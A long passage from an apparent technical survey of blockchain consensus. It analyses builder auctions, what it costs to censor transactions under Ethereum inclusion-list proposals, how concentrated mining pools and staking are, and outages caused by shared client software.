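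The new auction also lets a builder withhold its block after the proposer signs, which it can't do in MEV-Boost because the relay already has the block by then. Under EIP-7732, the builder has several seconds to decide whether to release it. Suppose it has bid 0.05 ether for a block in which it buys tokens to resell on another exchange. If the price then falls so far that the trade would lose 1 ether, the builder loses less by withholding the block and forfeiting the 0.05. If it had promised to pay by ordinary transfer, the protocol wouldn't collect even that. Withholding the block also delays everyone else's transactions in it.

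Researchers call this the free option problem. mike considers it the design's main weakness, because builders would be most likely to withhold blocks when markets are moving fastest. Client developers plan to have their software refuse bids from builders who withhold blocks. But a builder can also have an honest reason to withhold, such as weak support for the proposer's block, and the two cases may be hard to tell apart.

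Proposers also gain new tactics, such as showing one builder's signed bid to another and waiting for a better offer. *From PBS to ePBS* predicts that builders will respond by bidding low at first, which can reduce the proposer's income and let a less valuable block win. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a group of proposers and voters with more than 20% of the stake and control of consecutive blocks could remove a builder's contents from the chain and still make the builder pay.

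Nothing in the design stops builders from agreeing to bid low. The bots that Daian and colleagues studied came to raise their bids slowly without any agreement, and today's leading builders compete in about 7,200 auctions a day. mike expects builders to start hiding their bids from everyone except the proposer. Hidden bids would make it harder for cartel members to check on one another, but also for outsiders to notice the cartel.

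A proposer that suspects a cartel can build its own block, but only from transactions it can see. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* found that senders kept 30–40% of transactions out of public view, and that these paid almost 70% of all fees. Traders like Alice add to this private flow when they send orders straight to a builder to avoid being sandwiched. As more traders do this, a proposer can earn less from a block it builds itself.

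## Protocol designs against censorship

A builder's signed messages don't show whether it censored a missing transaction or left it out because it arrived late or offered too small a fee. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) counts a public transaction as censored if it had been circulating for at least three seconds before the slot began and would have fitted into the block had the builder taken the best-paying transactions first. In September 2025, Ethereum builders left out an average of 8.3 such transactions per block. But a builder that drops a transaction to make room for a lucrative private trade breaks this rule just as one that took a bribe does, so slashing builders for breaking it would punish a lot of ordinary business.

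### Filtering of sanctioned addresses

In August 2022, the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, a group of smart contracts that hide who is paying whom. Several relays announced that they would leave out transactions involving addresses on OFAC's list. Ethereum switched from miners to validators the following month, and at first these relays supplied more than 80% of the blocks sold through the builder market, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023).

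Wahrstätter and colleagues found that participants who censored sanctioned transactions produced 46% of blocks after the switch. *Price of Censorship* (Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and adds that about 35% of builders and half of relays were still censoring some transactions in early 2026. The newer figures are not shares of blocks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 46%.

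Filtering on this scale delays a payment but doesn't stop it. Even if 80% of blocks exclude Alice's payment at random, she waits only a minute on average.

The filters also had gaps. OFAC added new addresses on November 8, 2022, but the Flashbots relay did not update its list until November 10. Even so, only 0.21% of that relay's blocks broke the sanctions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of defences against MEV, found that three other relays that claimed to comply had let sanctioned transactions through before the update.

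The sanctions had a much larger effect on users. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that activity on Tornado Cash fell sharply and had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the US lifted the sanctions. A delay of a minute or less can hardly explain that decline, so fear of legal trouble probably deterred users more than the delay did.

### The cost of keeping a payment out

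*Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (Fox, Pai and Resnick, 2023) defines censorship resistance as the least an attacker must pay to keep a transaction off the ledger for a given time. If Alice offers the proposer a tip of *t*, keeping her payment out of one block costs the attacker *t*, because the proposer gives up the tip by excluding it. Keeping it out of *k* blocks with different proposers costs *kt*.

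On Ethereum, the tip is only a small part of the fee. The protocol destroys the rest, called the base fee, so a censor doesn't have to match it. Saraf and colleagues estimate that a censor typically needs to pay only 2–10% of what the user pays. For the median transaction in late 2025, Spiesberger and Hartenstein put the cost of censorship at about €0.10 per block. Most of that is the network fee for using a bribery contract, since the tip was about €0.01.

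A payment with a deadline gives someone a reason to pay for censorship. Suppose a smart contract holds $10,000 that Alice must claim within an hour, or it goes back to Bob. If she offers the median tip, Bob can keep her claim out of all 300 blocks in that hour for about €30.

Alice can defend herself by raising her tip. She pays it only once, when her claim gets in, but Bob has to match it in every block. With a tip of $34, he would have to spend $10,200 over 300 blocks to keep $10,000. If she had a day, or 7,200 blocks, a tip of $1.40 would be enough. Longer deadlines therefore make censorship more expensive, but everyone has to wait longer for a contract to settle.

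### An auction that closes in one block

Auctions are often time-sensitive. Fox and colleagues analyse one in which bidders have a single block to submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each bid carries a public tip. One bidder, Dan, can see the tips and pay the proposer to leave out his rivals' bids.

Suppose Alice and Dan are the only bidders, and each is equally likely to value the item at any amount between $0 and $1,000. Alice does best by tipping half of what the item is worth to her. If she values it at $600, she tips $300. Dan can pay the proposer $300 to drop Alice's bid and then win the item at a price of $0, because there is no second bid. He will do this whenever the item is worth at least $300 to him.

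Dan wins three times out of four. The seller receives nothing, instead of the average $333 from an honest auction, and the proposer collects an average of $250.

Adding bidders makes an auction easier to censor. A bidder who bribes the block producer does best by paying to exclude all rival bids together, so each rival's tip helps protect the others' bids. Each rival would rather let the others pay, and the total tip shrinks as the number of bidders grows. Spreading the auction over several blocks restores fair competition only if the number of blocks grows faster than the number of bidders.

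### A week to prove a fraud

Optimistic rollups face a similar problem when a watcher finds a false result and must prove it before the deadline. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much money the watcher needs to get past a censor.

Let *T* be the number of blocks before the deadline, *N* the number of transactions the proof requires, *D* the defender's budget and *A* the attacker's. At most one of the defender's transactions can enter each block. The defender's best strategy is to divide the budget evenly and offer *D*/*N* for each. To win, the attacker has to match that offer in *T* − *N* + 1 blocks, leaving the defender one block short. The attacker can therefore win if

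*A* ≥ (*T* − *N* + 1) × *D* ÷ *N*.

Arbitrum, a large rollup, allows a week, or about 50,000 blocks, for a fraud proof, which can take 60 transactions. Berger and colleagues assume that a successful attacker could steal all $10 billion held there. To stop the proof, the attacker would have to block 49,941 attempts to submit a transaction. If the defender has a little over $12 million and offers about $200,000 per transaction, blocking that many attempts would cost more than the attacker could steal.

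About 2% of proposers run standard software that takes the transactions with the highest tips. To censor the defender in their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block with transactions that pay more, at about 60 times the defender's offer. These proposers reduce the defender's required budget to $5.6 million.

Whoever pays the $5.6 million protects everyone with money in the rollup, so this is another second-order free-rider problem.

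### Inclusion lists enforced by the fork choice

An early remedy let each builder write a list of transactions that the next builder had to include. But a censor could pay one builder to leave Alice's payment out of both the block and the list, for about €0.11. Fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), set out in the proposal EIP-7805, divide the task among 16 validators. Stouka, Ma and Thiery (2025), in *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, and Spiesberger and Hartenstein describe how it works:

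1. **Listing.** The protocol assigns 16 validators to each slot as "includers". Each one picks transactions from those its own node has seen and broadcasts a list.
2. **Building.** The builder must include every valid transaction that appears on any list. It may leave some out only if the block is full. It can also add other transactions, and it still chooses the order.
3. **Voting.** The validators who vote on the block have also received the lists. They disregard a block that has room for a listed transaction but omits it.
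4. **Penalty.** Without their votes, the block drops out of the chain, and the builder loses everything it would have earned from it.

Under FOCIL, a censor has to bribe 17 parties to block a public payment: the 16 includers and the builder. FOCIL does not help a trader who sends an order privately to one builder, because the includers never see it. It also does not prevent sandwich trades.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that bribing includers to leave out a payment would cost at most €1.54 per block, or €15.40 for two minutes. Includers earn nothing for listing a payment and lose nothing by leaving it out, so any bribe above zero is enough. Almost all of the €1.54 goes to network fees for the bribery contract.

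That calculation assumes that every validator would accept a large enough bribe. If 10% of validators would list Alice's payment whatever they were offered, the chance that none of them is among the 16 includers is 0.9^16, or about 19%, and the chance of this happening ten times in a row is about one in 20 million. Without the lists, if 10% of proposers refused bribes, a censor would have a 35% chance of keeping her out of ten blocks in a row. FOCIL still needs some altruistic validators, but a small number can protect everyone.

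### Ways around the lists

A censor can make its bribes conditional. Stouka and colleagues consider bribes that depend on what other participants do, and Saraf and colleagues note that paying only for successful censorship is generally cheaper. An includer loses nothing by accepting such a bribe, even if it will probably never collect. If one altruist among 16 includers lists the targeted payment, the censor owes the other 15 nothing and can try again in the next slot.

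A builder can also use the exception for full blocks by adding its own transactions until there is no room for Alice's. It gets the tips back but not the base fee, which can rise by 12.5% after each full block. The tactic could work for a few blocks, but it soon becomes very expensive, because ten full blocks in a row would more than triple the base fee and 50 would multiply it by about 360.

A censor could also bribe the validators who vote on blocks, about 30,000 of them in each slot. At the price of two cents per vote that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculated, half the votes in a slot would cost less than $300, although the censor might have to pay again if validators in later slots rejected the block. A coalition with more than half of all stake could ignore the lists without bribing anyone.

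The lists also create legal risks. A builder or proposer in a country that forbids processing certain payments would have to include any that are listed or lose the block. Saraf and colleagues warn that this could push proposers into fewer countries. An includer can avoid the problem by leaving the payment off its list, but a validator that votes for the resulting block endorses a block containing the forbidden payment.

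Paying includers would make them more expensive to bribe. Berger and colleagues find that with 20 includers, the defender of a rollup would need less than $1 million instead of $12 million, but in their model the defender pays whoever lists the transaction. FOCIL has no such payments yet. Stouka and colleagues, who study how to divide fees between includers and the builder, point out that the builder must get a share. If includers took everything, a builder with more transactions than space would have no reason to choose the ones that users sent.

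FOCIL is the main change to voting rules planned for Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, and in September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation ranked it as a must-ship item. It now looks likely to arrive later than Spiesberger and Hartenstein's estimate of late 2026, because Glamsterdam has to come first and still had no date for the main network when EconoTimes reported on it on November 27. The same day, Ribeiro (2026) reported in *Atualização Glamsterdam do Ethereum finalmente ganha data* that developers were debating whether Hegotá should prioritize security against quantum computers.

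### Several proposers at once

With simultaneous proposers, no single participant decides what a block contains. For example, 16 proposers could each produce part of the block, and the protocol would combine the parts. A payment enters the block if any of them includes it, so a censor would have to bribe all 16.

With ordinary tips, this costs only €1.60 per block for the median payment, hardly more than under FOCIL. Fox and colleagues propose a "twin tip" to raise the cost. Alice offers a large tip *T* if only one proposer includes her payment, and a small tip *t* to each proposer if several do. Suppose *T* is $100 and *t* is 10 cents. Normally all 16 proposers include the payment, and she pays $1.60. But if a censor persuades 15 of them to leave it out, the last one can earn $100 by including it. Any of the 16 could be that last proposer, so the censor has to offer each of them $100, or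 $1,600 in total.

This protection depends on the proposers competing. If all 16 belonged to one cartel, they could earn at most $100 from Alice by having one member include her payment and share the tip. A censor could then bribe the whole cartel for just over $100.

Letting many proposers include the same transaction also wastes space. Saraf and colleagues examine a fee rule that discourages this by having the user pay the tip only if exactly one proposer includes the transaction. With Ethereum's fees in early 2026, a censor would have to spend about 9% of what the user pays if there were one proposer, and 2.5 times what the user pays if there were 49. The space lost to duplicates levels off quickly as the number of proposers grows, so adding more proposers wastes little extra space. But a user could avoid the tip by getting a friendly proposer to duplicate the transaction. The model also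 assumes that proposers do not collude and that bribes are unconditional.

Unlike FOCIL, this design lets a proposer obey local law without losing its part of the block. The payments that proposer refuses become more profitable for proposers elsewhere. But the protocol needs a new rule for ordering transactions from different proposers. Fox and colleagues also warn that attackers could slow the network by flooding it with transactions through many proposers at once.

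### Encrypted transactions

Encryption could stop a censor from recognizing the payment it wants to exclude. If a block would normally contain 100 encrypted payments with tips of 10 cents each, a censor who can't tell them apart has to pay the proposer $10 to leave out all 100. But the censor still has only one proposer to bribe, and the proposer can leave out a payment without reading it.

Public details can also reveal what encryption hides. In the auction, Dan never saw Alice's sealed bid, but he could infer from her $300 tip that she valued the item at $600. He also didn't need to tell the bids apart, because he wanted to remove all of them. Twin tips solve both problems. With two simultaneous proposers, Alice could offer a large tip of $1,000 however much she valued the item, so the tip would reveal nothing about her valuation. Dan would have to pay $2,000 to exclude her from an auction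 for an item worth at most $1,000 to him.

If any 67 members of a 100-member committee can jointly use the decryption key, a censor could bribe 67 of them to decrypt payments early, then pay the proposer to exclude the one it wants to block. Any 34 members could also hold up everyone's payments by refusing to decrypt them.

Fox and colleagues argue that encryption will not prevent censorship unless the protocol also limits what proposers may leave out. Validators could, for example, jointly calculate which encrypted transactions offer the highest tips and reject any block that omits them. A proposer might still omit them for a bribe larger than its income from the block.

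### Making builders list what they leave out

None of these designs can prove who censored a payment. Spiesberger and Hartenstein try to solve this with FairFIL, which requires builders to disclose their omissions:

1. With each block, the builder publishes a list of the public transactions that it left out but that should have fitted, provided that they can still go into the next block.
2. Validators work out from their own records what the block should have contained. If a majority finds an omission that is not on the list, the block fails and the builder loses its income from it.
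3. The next builder must include everything on the list or lose its own block.

A censor can still buy a delay of one block for €0.10. To extend it, the censor has to compensate a builder for losing a whole block, which costs about €28 on average. The table gives the costs of censoring a median payment under each design, including AUCIL, which pays 32 includers and holds an auction to combine their lists:

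| Design | Parties to bribe in each block | One block | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum in early 2026 | 1 | €0.10 | €1 |
| FOCIL | 17 | Up to €1.54 | Up to €15.40 |
| 16 simultaneous proposers | 16 | Up to €1.60 | Up to €16 |
| AUCIL | 33 | Up to €3.30 | Up to €33 |
| FairFIL | 1 | €0.10 | €141 |

FairFIL costs the most to defeat over ten blocks because the censor has to sacrifice every second block. It also comes closest to meeting the premise that violations leave evidence code can check. But that evidence is a majority's view of which transactions were circulating, so an honest builder with a poor connection could lose its block. Spiesberger and Hartenstein found that this should be rare. In 98% of the blocks they reconstructed, a monitoring node in Frankfurt had received at least 98.5% of the required transactions within three seconds of their first appearance.

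Even FairFIL would not fully protect Alice's $10,000 claim. If she offered only the median tip, censoring it for an hour would cost Bob up to €462 under FOCIL or about €4,200 under FairFIL. But under FairFIL he would have to destroy 150 of the hour's 300 blocks, which other users would almost certainly notice.

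## Concentration of hashpower and stake

Automatic enforcement depends on enforcers who decide independently, so it matters how many of them there are. A common measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of entities whose combined share of hashpower or stake passes a critical threshold. The thresholds that matter here are one third, which is enough to stop finality on Ethereum or to profit from selfish mining on Bitcoin, and one half, which is enough to control the fork choice on both.

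### Current counts

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* covers 1,008 blocks, about a week of mining, up to early October 2026. Foundry found 26.6% of them, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, so it takes two pools to pass one third of the blocks and three to pass half. In a sample this small, luck alone can move the combined share of two pools by three percentage points, so Foundry and AntPool may have had half the hashpower between them. An earlier Hashrate Index snapshot from 2026 has different shares, but the number of pools needed to pass each threshold is the same.

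Jiang and colleagues list Ethereum's ten largest staking entities in 2026. Lido has 22.3% of the stake, Binance 8.3% and the staking service ether.fi 5.2%, so these three together hold more than one third. With Coinbase, Kraken, Figment and Blockdaemon included, seven entities hold 50.5%.

The list leaves out Bitmine, a company that stakes its own ether. EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026) reports that it had 5.2 million ether staked on October 25. That is 13% of the 40.2 million total that the asset manager Bitwise (2026) estimates, or 12% of the 43.8 million that EconoTimes reported for the end of September. Lido's share had fallen to 20.7% by June, according to the research firm Four Pillars. Lido and Bitmine together have 33.7% of all stake using Bitwise's total or 32.6% using EconoTimes', so whether they could stop finality depends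 on which total is right. It takes about five entities to pass one half of all stake.

These numbers change greatly with the unit of counting:

| Unit | To pass one third | To pass one half |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining machines | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
| Bitcoin pools, by name | 2 | 3 |
| Bitcoin pools, with AntPool's suspected partners counted as part of it | 2 | 2 |
| Ethereum validators | About 330,000 | About 500,000 |
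| Ethereum operators, with Lido's counted separately | 5 | 14 to 20 |
| Ethereum staking entities | 2 or 3 | About 5 |

The first row assumes that every machine computes 200 trillion hashes per second. The third row relies on *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the Bitcoin developer b10c (2025). A pool sends its members a template, which is a block that is complete except for the solution to the puzzle. Several smaller pools were sending out templates very similar to AntPool's, which suggests they were passing on AntPool's work under their own names. If the same pools were still doing so in October, AntPool's real share that month was 31.7% rather than 21.0%, and AntPool and Foundry together had more than half.

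b10c estimates that AntPool and its partners had about 40% of Bitcoin's hashpower in 2023 and the first half of 2024. A pool of that size has roughly an even chance of replacing six blocks.

Names can mislead on other blockchains too. The ten largest validators on Solana have only 22.5% of the stake, and at least 18 would have to combine to hold more than one third. But two of the ten are called "Figment" and "Ledger by Figment", and together they would be the largest. On Ethereum, Dune, the data company whose figures Jiang and colleagues used, identifies stakers from clues such as deposit addresses and withdrawal instructions, so a large owner who used unconnected addresses could be counted as many small ones.

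Nobody knows how many people own the staked ether, because exchanges and services such as Lido hold it for their customers. There are certainly many more owners than staking entities, but most owners have no say in how validators vote, so their number can be the wrong measure of concentration.

### Why miners join pools

A miner with one machine that computes 200 trillion hashes per second would find a Bitcoin block about once every 91 years. The block would be worth about $270,000 at the October price, but the miner has to pay for electricity every month. Joining a pool would give the miner a steady income of about $8 a day instead.

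Pools face the same problem on a smaller scale. Many pay their members a fixed amount for every near-solution, whether or not the pool finds a block. A pool that expects four blocks a week will find two or fewer about one week in four. A pool that expects 268, as Foundry might, will rarely miss that number by more than 12%. Small pools therefore need large reserves for their size, which may be why some prefer to relay AntPool's work and let AntPool bear the risk.

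According to b10c, the two largest pools' combined share of the hashpower rose from less than 30% in May 2017 to more than 55% in December 2023, then fell to 48% by October 2026. The largest pools include AntPool, owned by Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines, and Foundry, backed by the investment company Digital Currency Group, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*.

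### Exchanges and liquid staking

Ethereum validators earn rewards for voting in every epoch, so their income is steadier than a solo miner's, but they have other reasons to use a large service. Running a validator requires a reliable computer, some technical skill and a deposit of 32 ether, which the owner can't spend. In June 2026, newcomers also had to wait more than 50 days to start staking.

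Exchanges already hold many people's coins and can stake them for a fee. *Leave Lido Alone*, an article by the crypto news site Bankless, criticizes exchanges for controlling both the deposits and the computers that vote with them. But exchanges' shares of stake can change quickly. CryptoSlate's *A sudden shift in Ethereum staking is draining billions from exchanges* cites figures from the staking company Everstake, in which Coinbase's share fell from 10.17% to 5.54% while Binance's stake grew from 2.02 million to 3.14 million ether.

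Liquid staking solves the problem of locked coins. Alice sends any amount of ether to Lido and receives the same amount of a token called stETH, which represents her deposit and its rewards. If she needs money, she can sell the token or borrow against it instead of waiting to withdraw. Such a token is more useful if many traders and lenders accept it, so the largest service tends to attract more deposits.

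That advantage once seemed likely to carry Lido past one third. Fortune reported in June 2022 that Lido had 32% of all staked ether, which was already causing alarm. Its share had fallen to about 23.9% by September 2025 and 20.7% by June 2026. Four Pillars points out that this happened even though hardly anyone left. Lido's deposits grew from 4.1 million to 8.6 million ether over four years, but institutions such as Bitmine staked even more without using Lido.

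### Who controls Lido's validators

Three groups share control of Lido. Depositors own the ether. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules and on which companies may run its main group of validators. Those companies, called node operators, hold the keys that sign the validators' blocks and votes, so LDO holders can't sign a block. The operators can't withdraw the deposits.

Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) reports that Lido has 700 operators, but 34 professional ones run about 88% of its stake. Those 34 control about 18% of all staked ether, an average of roughly half a percent each. To attack Ethereum with Lido's stake, someone would have to persuade most of them to run altered software.

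LDO holders could apply pressure, though. In Blockworks' *Did Lido fly too close to the sun?*, a critic called Nixo warns that a company could secretly lobby for a change, and that hostile LDO holders could punish operators who resisted. Lido has since given depositors a defence called dual governance. Depositors who object to a vote can delay it by locking up their stETH, and if enough of them do, they can withdraw their ether before the decision takes effect. Lido disclosed a flaw in the withdrawal procedure but said that no user had lost money, according to BeInCrypto's *Lido's Market Share Hits 3-Year Low*.

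Lido therefore counts as more than one decider but fewer than 700. Something close to 34 seems right for a conspiracy that needs signatures. For a rule change that operators would accept without complaint, the relevant number is the few large LDO holders who could win a vote.

Will Shannon, who oversees Lido's arrangements with operators, told Sandmark that exchanges are the greater danger because Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together have around 30% of the stake. In the list from Jiang and colleagues, they have only 16.6%. His broader point holds even at the smaller figure, because each exchange mostly runs its own validators and can change how they vote without asking anyone.

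### Owning power and directing it

A mining pool directs machines that mostly belong to other people, who can move them to another pool. In June 2014, the pool GHash.io passed half of Bitcoin's hashpower. Many of its miners left, and GHash.io promised to stay below 40%. Switching took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, so miners could easily punish the pool this way, but they had to be able to see its share. A miner who wants to avoid AntPool today may unknowingly join a smaller pool that uses AntPool's block templates.

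Some newer pools separate paying miners from choosing transactions. Ocean and DEMAND let members build their own block templates, so neither pool could censor Alice's payment simply by leaving it out of everyone's blocks. Ocean's share grew from less than 1% in April 2025 to 2.9% in October 2026, which is too small to change the counts. Members still rely on their pool for income, and it could refuse to pay for blocks it objected to.

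Attackers can also direct hashpower without the consent of either the pool or the owner. In November 2026, attackers diverted hashpower from more than 1,000 mining sites by rerouting connections. A mining machine works on whatever template it receives, and most machines still use an old protocol that gives them no way to check who sent it. An attacker who controls the connection can collect the rewards or choose the block, while the owner still pays for the electricity.

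The models of majority attacks assume that an attacker must buy or rent hashpower, or bribe miners for it. A thief does not have to do any of these, and has no mining business to lose if the coin collapses. The number of affected sites does not show how close the attackers came to a dangerous share of hashpower, since a site can hold ten machines or ten thousand. Newer protocols encrypt the connection between the machine and the pool, and let the machine verify the pool's identity. This would stop an attacker who impersonates the pool on the network, but not one who has changed the machine's settings.

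On Ethereum, moving stake away from an operator is slower than switching mining pools. The split between owners and operators also weakens slashing as a deterrent. Suppose an operator earns $100 a year for running a validator with $66,000 of other people's ether. If it signs two conflicting blocks, the depositors bear most of the loss. The operator loses its reputation and its fees, perhaps $500 over five years, and might be sued. Calculations that compare a bribe with a validator's deposit assume that whoever takes the bribe also owns the deposit, which is false for much of Ethereum's stake.

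### Does concentration make collusion more likely?

A small group can coordinate more easily than a large one. The heads of three mining pools could agree on a plan in one phone call, without smart contracts to hold bribes or register willing attackers. They could also check on one another, because each pool's blocks are public. A small group is also easier for governments and criminals to coerce, because they have fewer people to threaten.

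On the other hand, a large owner has more to lose. Bitmine held 6.05 million ether in October, staked and unstaked, so a 10% fall in the price would cost it about $1.4 billion. The owner of a single validator would lose about $7,500 and could reasonably assume that their vote made no difference. Large validators would have another reason to refuse if, as in the model of censorship cartels, they lost income by joining one.

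But this restraint applies to owners, and most of the largest entities mainly manage other people's coins or machines. An attack by Lido would hurt its depositors and operators, as Shannon argues, but most of the damage would fall on the depositors, who do not sign the blocks. An exchange that stakes customers' coins is in a similar position, and exchanges have already used customers' coins to help an investor take over the Steem blockchain. Concentration is therefore most dangerous when a few parties direct a lot of power that they don't own. By that standard, three pools with 64% of Bitcoin's hashpower are more worrying than Bitmine, although Bitmine is a more convenient target for a court order.

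### What operators say

Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, studied validator operators through seven interviews and 35 survey responses (14 incomplete), mostly from Cosmos, a family of linked proof-of-stake blockchains. On these networks, coin owners assign their stake to a validator, which votes on their behalf.

When the interviewers asked what stops validators from forming a cartel, one operator answered "money" and, much like Nakamoto, reasoned that validators would not want to ruin the coin. Lynham and Goodell agree that this fear is what protects these ledgers in practice, but doubt that it is reliable, because a fall in price after an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary market swings, and some participants might accept the loss to get the change they want.

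The operators described dependence on a patron as another restraint. Many blockchains have a foundation that holds a large stock of coins and assigns some of them to validators it favours. In the survey, 76% said that support from a blockchain's team always or usually determined whether running a validator there was profitable. An operator who depends on this support has good reason not to join a cartel against the foundation, and equally good reason to do what the foundation wants. A hundred such validators may therefore all vote the same way, even if they are independent companies with separate machines.

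One interviewee said that a single group could run ten validators under different names and nobody would have a good way to find out. A survey respondent dismissed the Nakamoto coefficient as "decentralization theater". Lynham and Goodell conclude that spreading power more widely changes who can force a rewrite of the ledger, but not how likely a rewrite is. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they classified the ways rewrites can happen but didn't measure how often they occur. The sample is also small, and operators who were colluding were unlikely to volunteer to discuss it.

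The study also found that Cosmos validators and coin owners have often voted to undo slashing, which is an automatic penalty, including on the networks Chihuahua and Persistence. This may be fair after an honest mistake, but an operator with powerful friends could hope for the same treatment after a deliberate offence.

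## Shared software and failures that look like collusion

Validators with different owners can still fail together if they depend on the same software. An Ethereum node runs an execution client, which checks transactions, and a consensus client, which handles blocks, votes and the fork choice. Separate teams have written several implementations of each, so a bug in one doesn't necessarily affect the whole network. But if 10,000 validators run the same implementation and a block triggers a bug in it, they can all make the same mistake at the same time without coordinating.

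Shared hosts and signing services can also make many validators fail at once. When a data centre loses its connection, every validator in it goes offline. A large operator may keep thousands of validator keys in one signing service. If the service stops, none of those validators can vote. If the operator starts a second copy that has no record of what the first one signed, the validators may all cast contradictory votes.

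Running an uncommon client makes the whole network safer, but the operator bears the effort and expense of switching and the risk of using less widely tested software. Each operator therefore has a reason to let others run the uncommon clients.

### Client shares

*Client diversity*, an ethereum.org guide, gives shares for October 2025. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* counted the nodes it could reach in June 2026:

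| Client | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | | |
| Lighthouse | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Prysm | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Teku | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| **Execution** | | |
| Geth | 41% | 39.5% |
| Nethermind | 38% | 27.2% |
| Besu | 16% | 11.5% |
| Reth | 2% | 14.6% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, and a count of nodes can differ greatly from a count of stake, since one node may host a single validator or thousands. A reply to *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* puts Lighthouse's share at 69% of validators using the Flashbots relay. That figure includes operators who run several clients side by side, some of whom let a validator vote only when most of its clients agree. Lighthouse probably has more than one third of stake, but how close it is to two thirds is uncertain.

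### A faulty client at three sizes

Suppose 100 validators have equal stakes, and some of them run a client that wrongly accepts an invalid block. Correct clients reject the block however many votes it gets, so the chain splits:

| Faulty validators | Finality | What the faulty validators lose | What happens to the correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Continues on the correct chain | Rewards, plus small penalties for missed votes | They carry on, with some empty slots |
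| 40 | Stops on both chains | Part of their deposits, through the inactivity leak | They earn nothing for voting until finality returns |
| 70 | Stops on the correct chain, while the faulty clients finalize the invalid one | Up to their whole deposits | They are outvoted and may struggle to find one another |

A client that crashes does less damage, because offline validators can't finalize anything, but it can still stop finality if validators with more than a third of the stake use it.

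### Below one third: Prysm in December 2025

At about 2:45 UTC on December 4, 2025, nearly all nodes running Prysm began to stall. According to Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, other nodes that had probably fallen behind were sending votes that referred to an old block. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt the ledger's state at that block. Some nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once, ran out of computing power and missed their turns to propose and vote. Developers had put the faulty code on test networks a month earlier, but nothing there had triggered the bug.

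Over the next four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and validators missed about 382 ether in voting rewards. Participation fell to 75%, not far above the two thirds that finality requires. At 4:34 the developers announced a workaround that only required operators to change a setting, and by 6:00 participation was above 90% again. Ethereum kept finalizing throughout, and Offchain Labs credits client diversity with preventing any disruption that users would have noticed.

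### Above one third: May 2023

A similar fault had stopped finality twice in May 2023. Votes for old blocks overwhelmed Teku as well as Prysm, which ran only about a third of the network, and participation fell to 30.7% on May 12. Some of those votes came from clients working as designed. Lighthouse, for example, kept voting for an old block when its execution client stopped responding.

The second outage lasted nine epochs, or about an hour, which was long enough to start the inactivity leak. The leak cost validators an estimated 28 ether in total. The network recovered without an emergency release. Lighthouse nodes had kept working because they discarded the old votes. Offchain Labs considers discarding them the better choice in this case, but warns that it could have made matters worse if the network had really split.

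### Above two thirds: Holesky in February 2025

A faulty group of 70 validators can't return to the correct chain just by installing a fix. Suppose they accept an invalid block after the checkpoint at height 10, and their votes justify checkpoints 11 and 12 on the invalid chain. The latest justified checkpoint on the correct chain is still 10. A vote there from 10 to 13 would surround their earlier vote from 11 to 12, which is a slashable offence. They can accept the slashing, or stop voting while the leak drains about half of each deposit and the protocol expels them. A group of 40 avoids this problem because it lacks the votes to justify a checkpoint on the invalid chain.

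A shared configuration error split Holesky, a test network whose coins have no value, on February 24, 2025, just after an upgrade called Pectra. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five execution client teams had not set the right address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. As a result, Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted a block that Erigon and Reth rejected.

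Developers found the cause within an hour, but by then more than two thirds of validators had voted for the block. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes how this hindered nodes trying to join the correct chain. A Lighthouse node that is catching up follows the heaviest votes before it checks the transactions, and it won't leave a justified checkpoint. Such nodes got stuck on the invalid chain until developers added a way to reject the bad block by hand. Without finality, nodes also couldn't discard old data, and Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

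Validator software normally keeps a record of past votes and refuses to sign a contradictory one. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) at first told operators to leave this protection on, because slashings were making the network less stable. On February 28 it told them to remove the protection. According to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*, developers wanted blocks in 75% of slots before they coordinated mass slashings. CoinDesk's *Ethereum’s Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025) reported that finality returned on March 10. Validators who followed the advice to remove the protection could look, from their signatures alone, like a coalition that had tried to finalize two histories.

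Ethereum's main network once faced the same danger. In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind took 8% of validators offline, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. At the time, 84% of validators ran Geth, so a similar outage in Geth would have stopped finality. If Geth had instead accepted an invalid block, its validators could have finalized an invalid chain.

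### Hosts, libraries and staking services in 2026

On February 14, 2026, a router bug at a data centre cut off 5,572 Lido validators for about three and a quarter hours. *[Post-Mortem] Launchnodes DC Outage* puts the total loss at 3.836 ether, or about $1.40 per validator at the November price. Launchnodes, the operator, had changed nothing. The data centre was doing maintenance that it expected not to affect customers.

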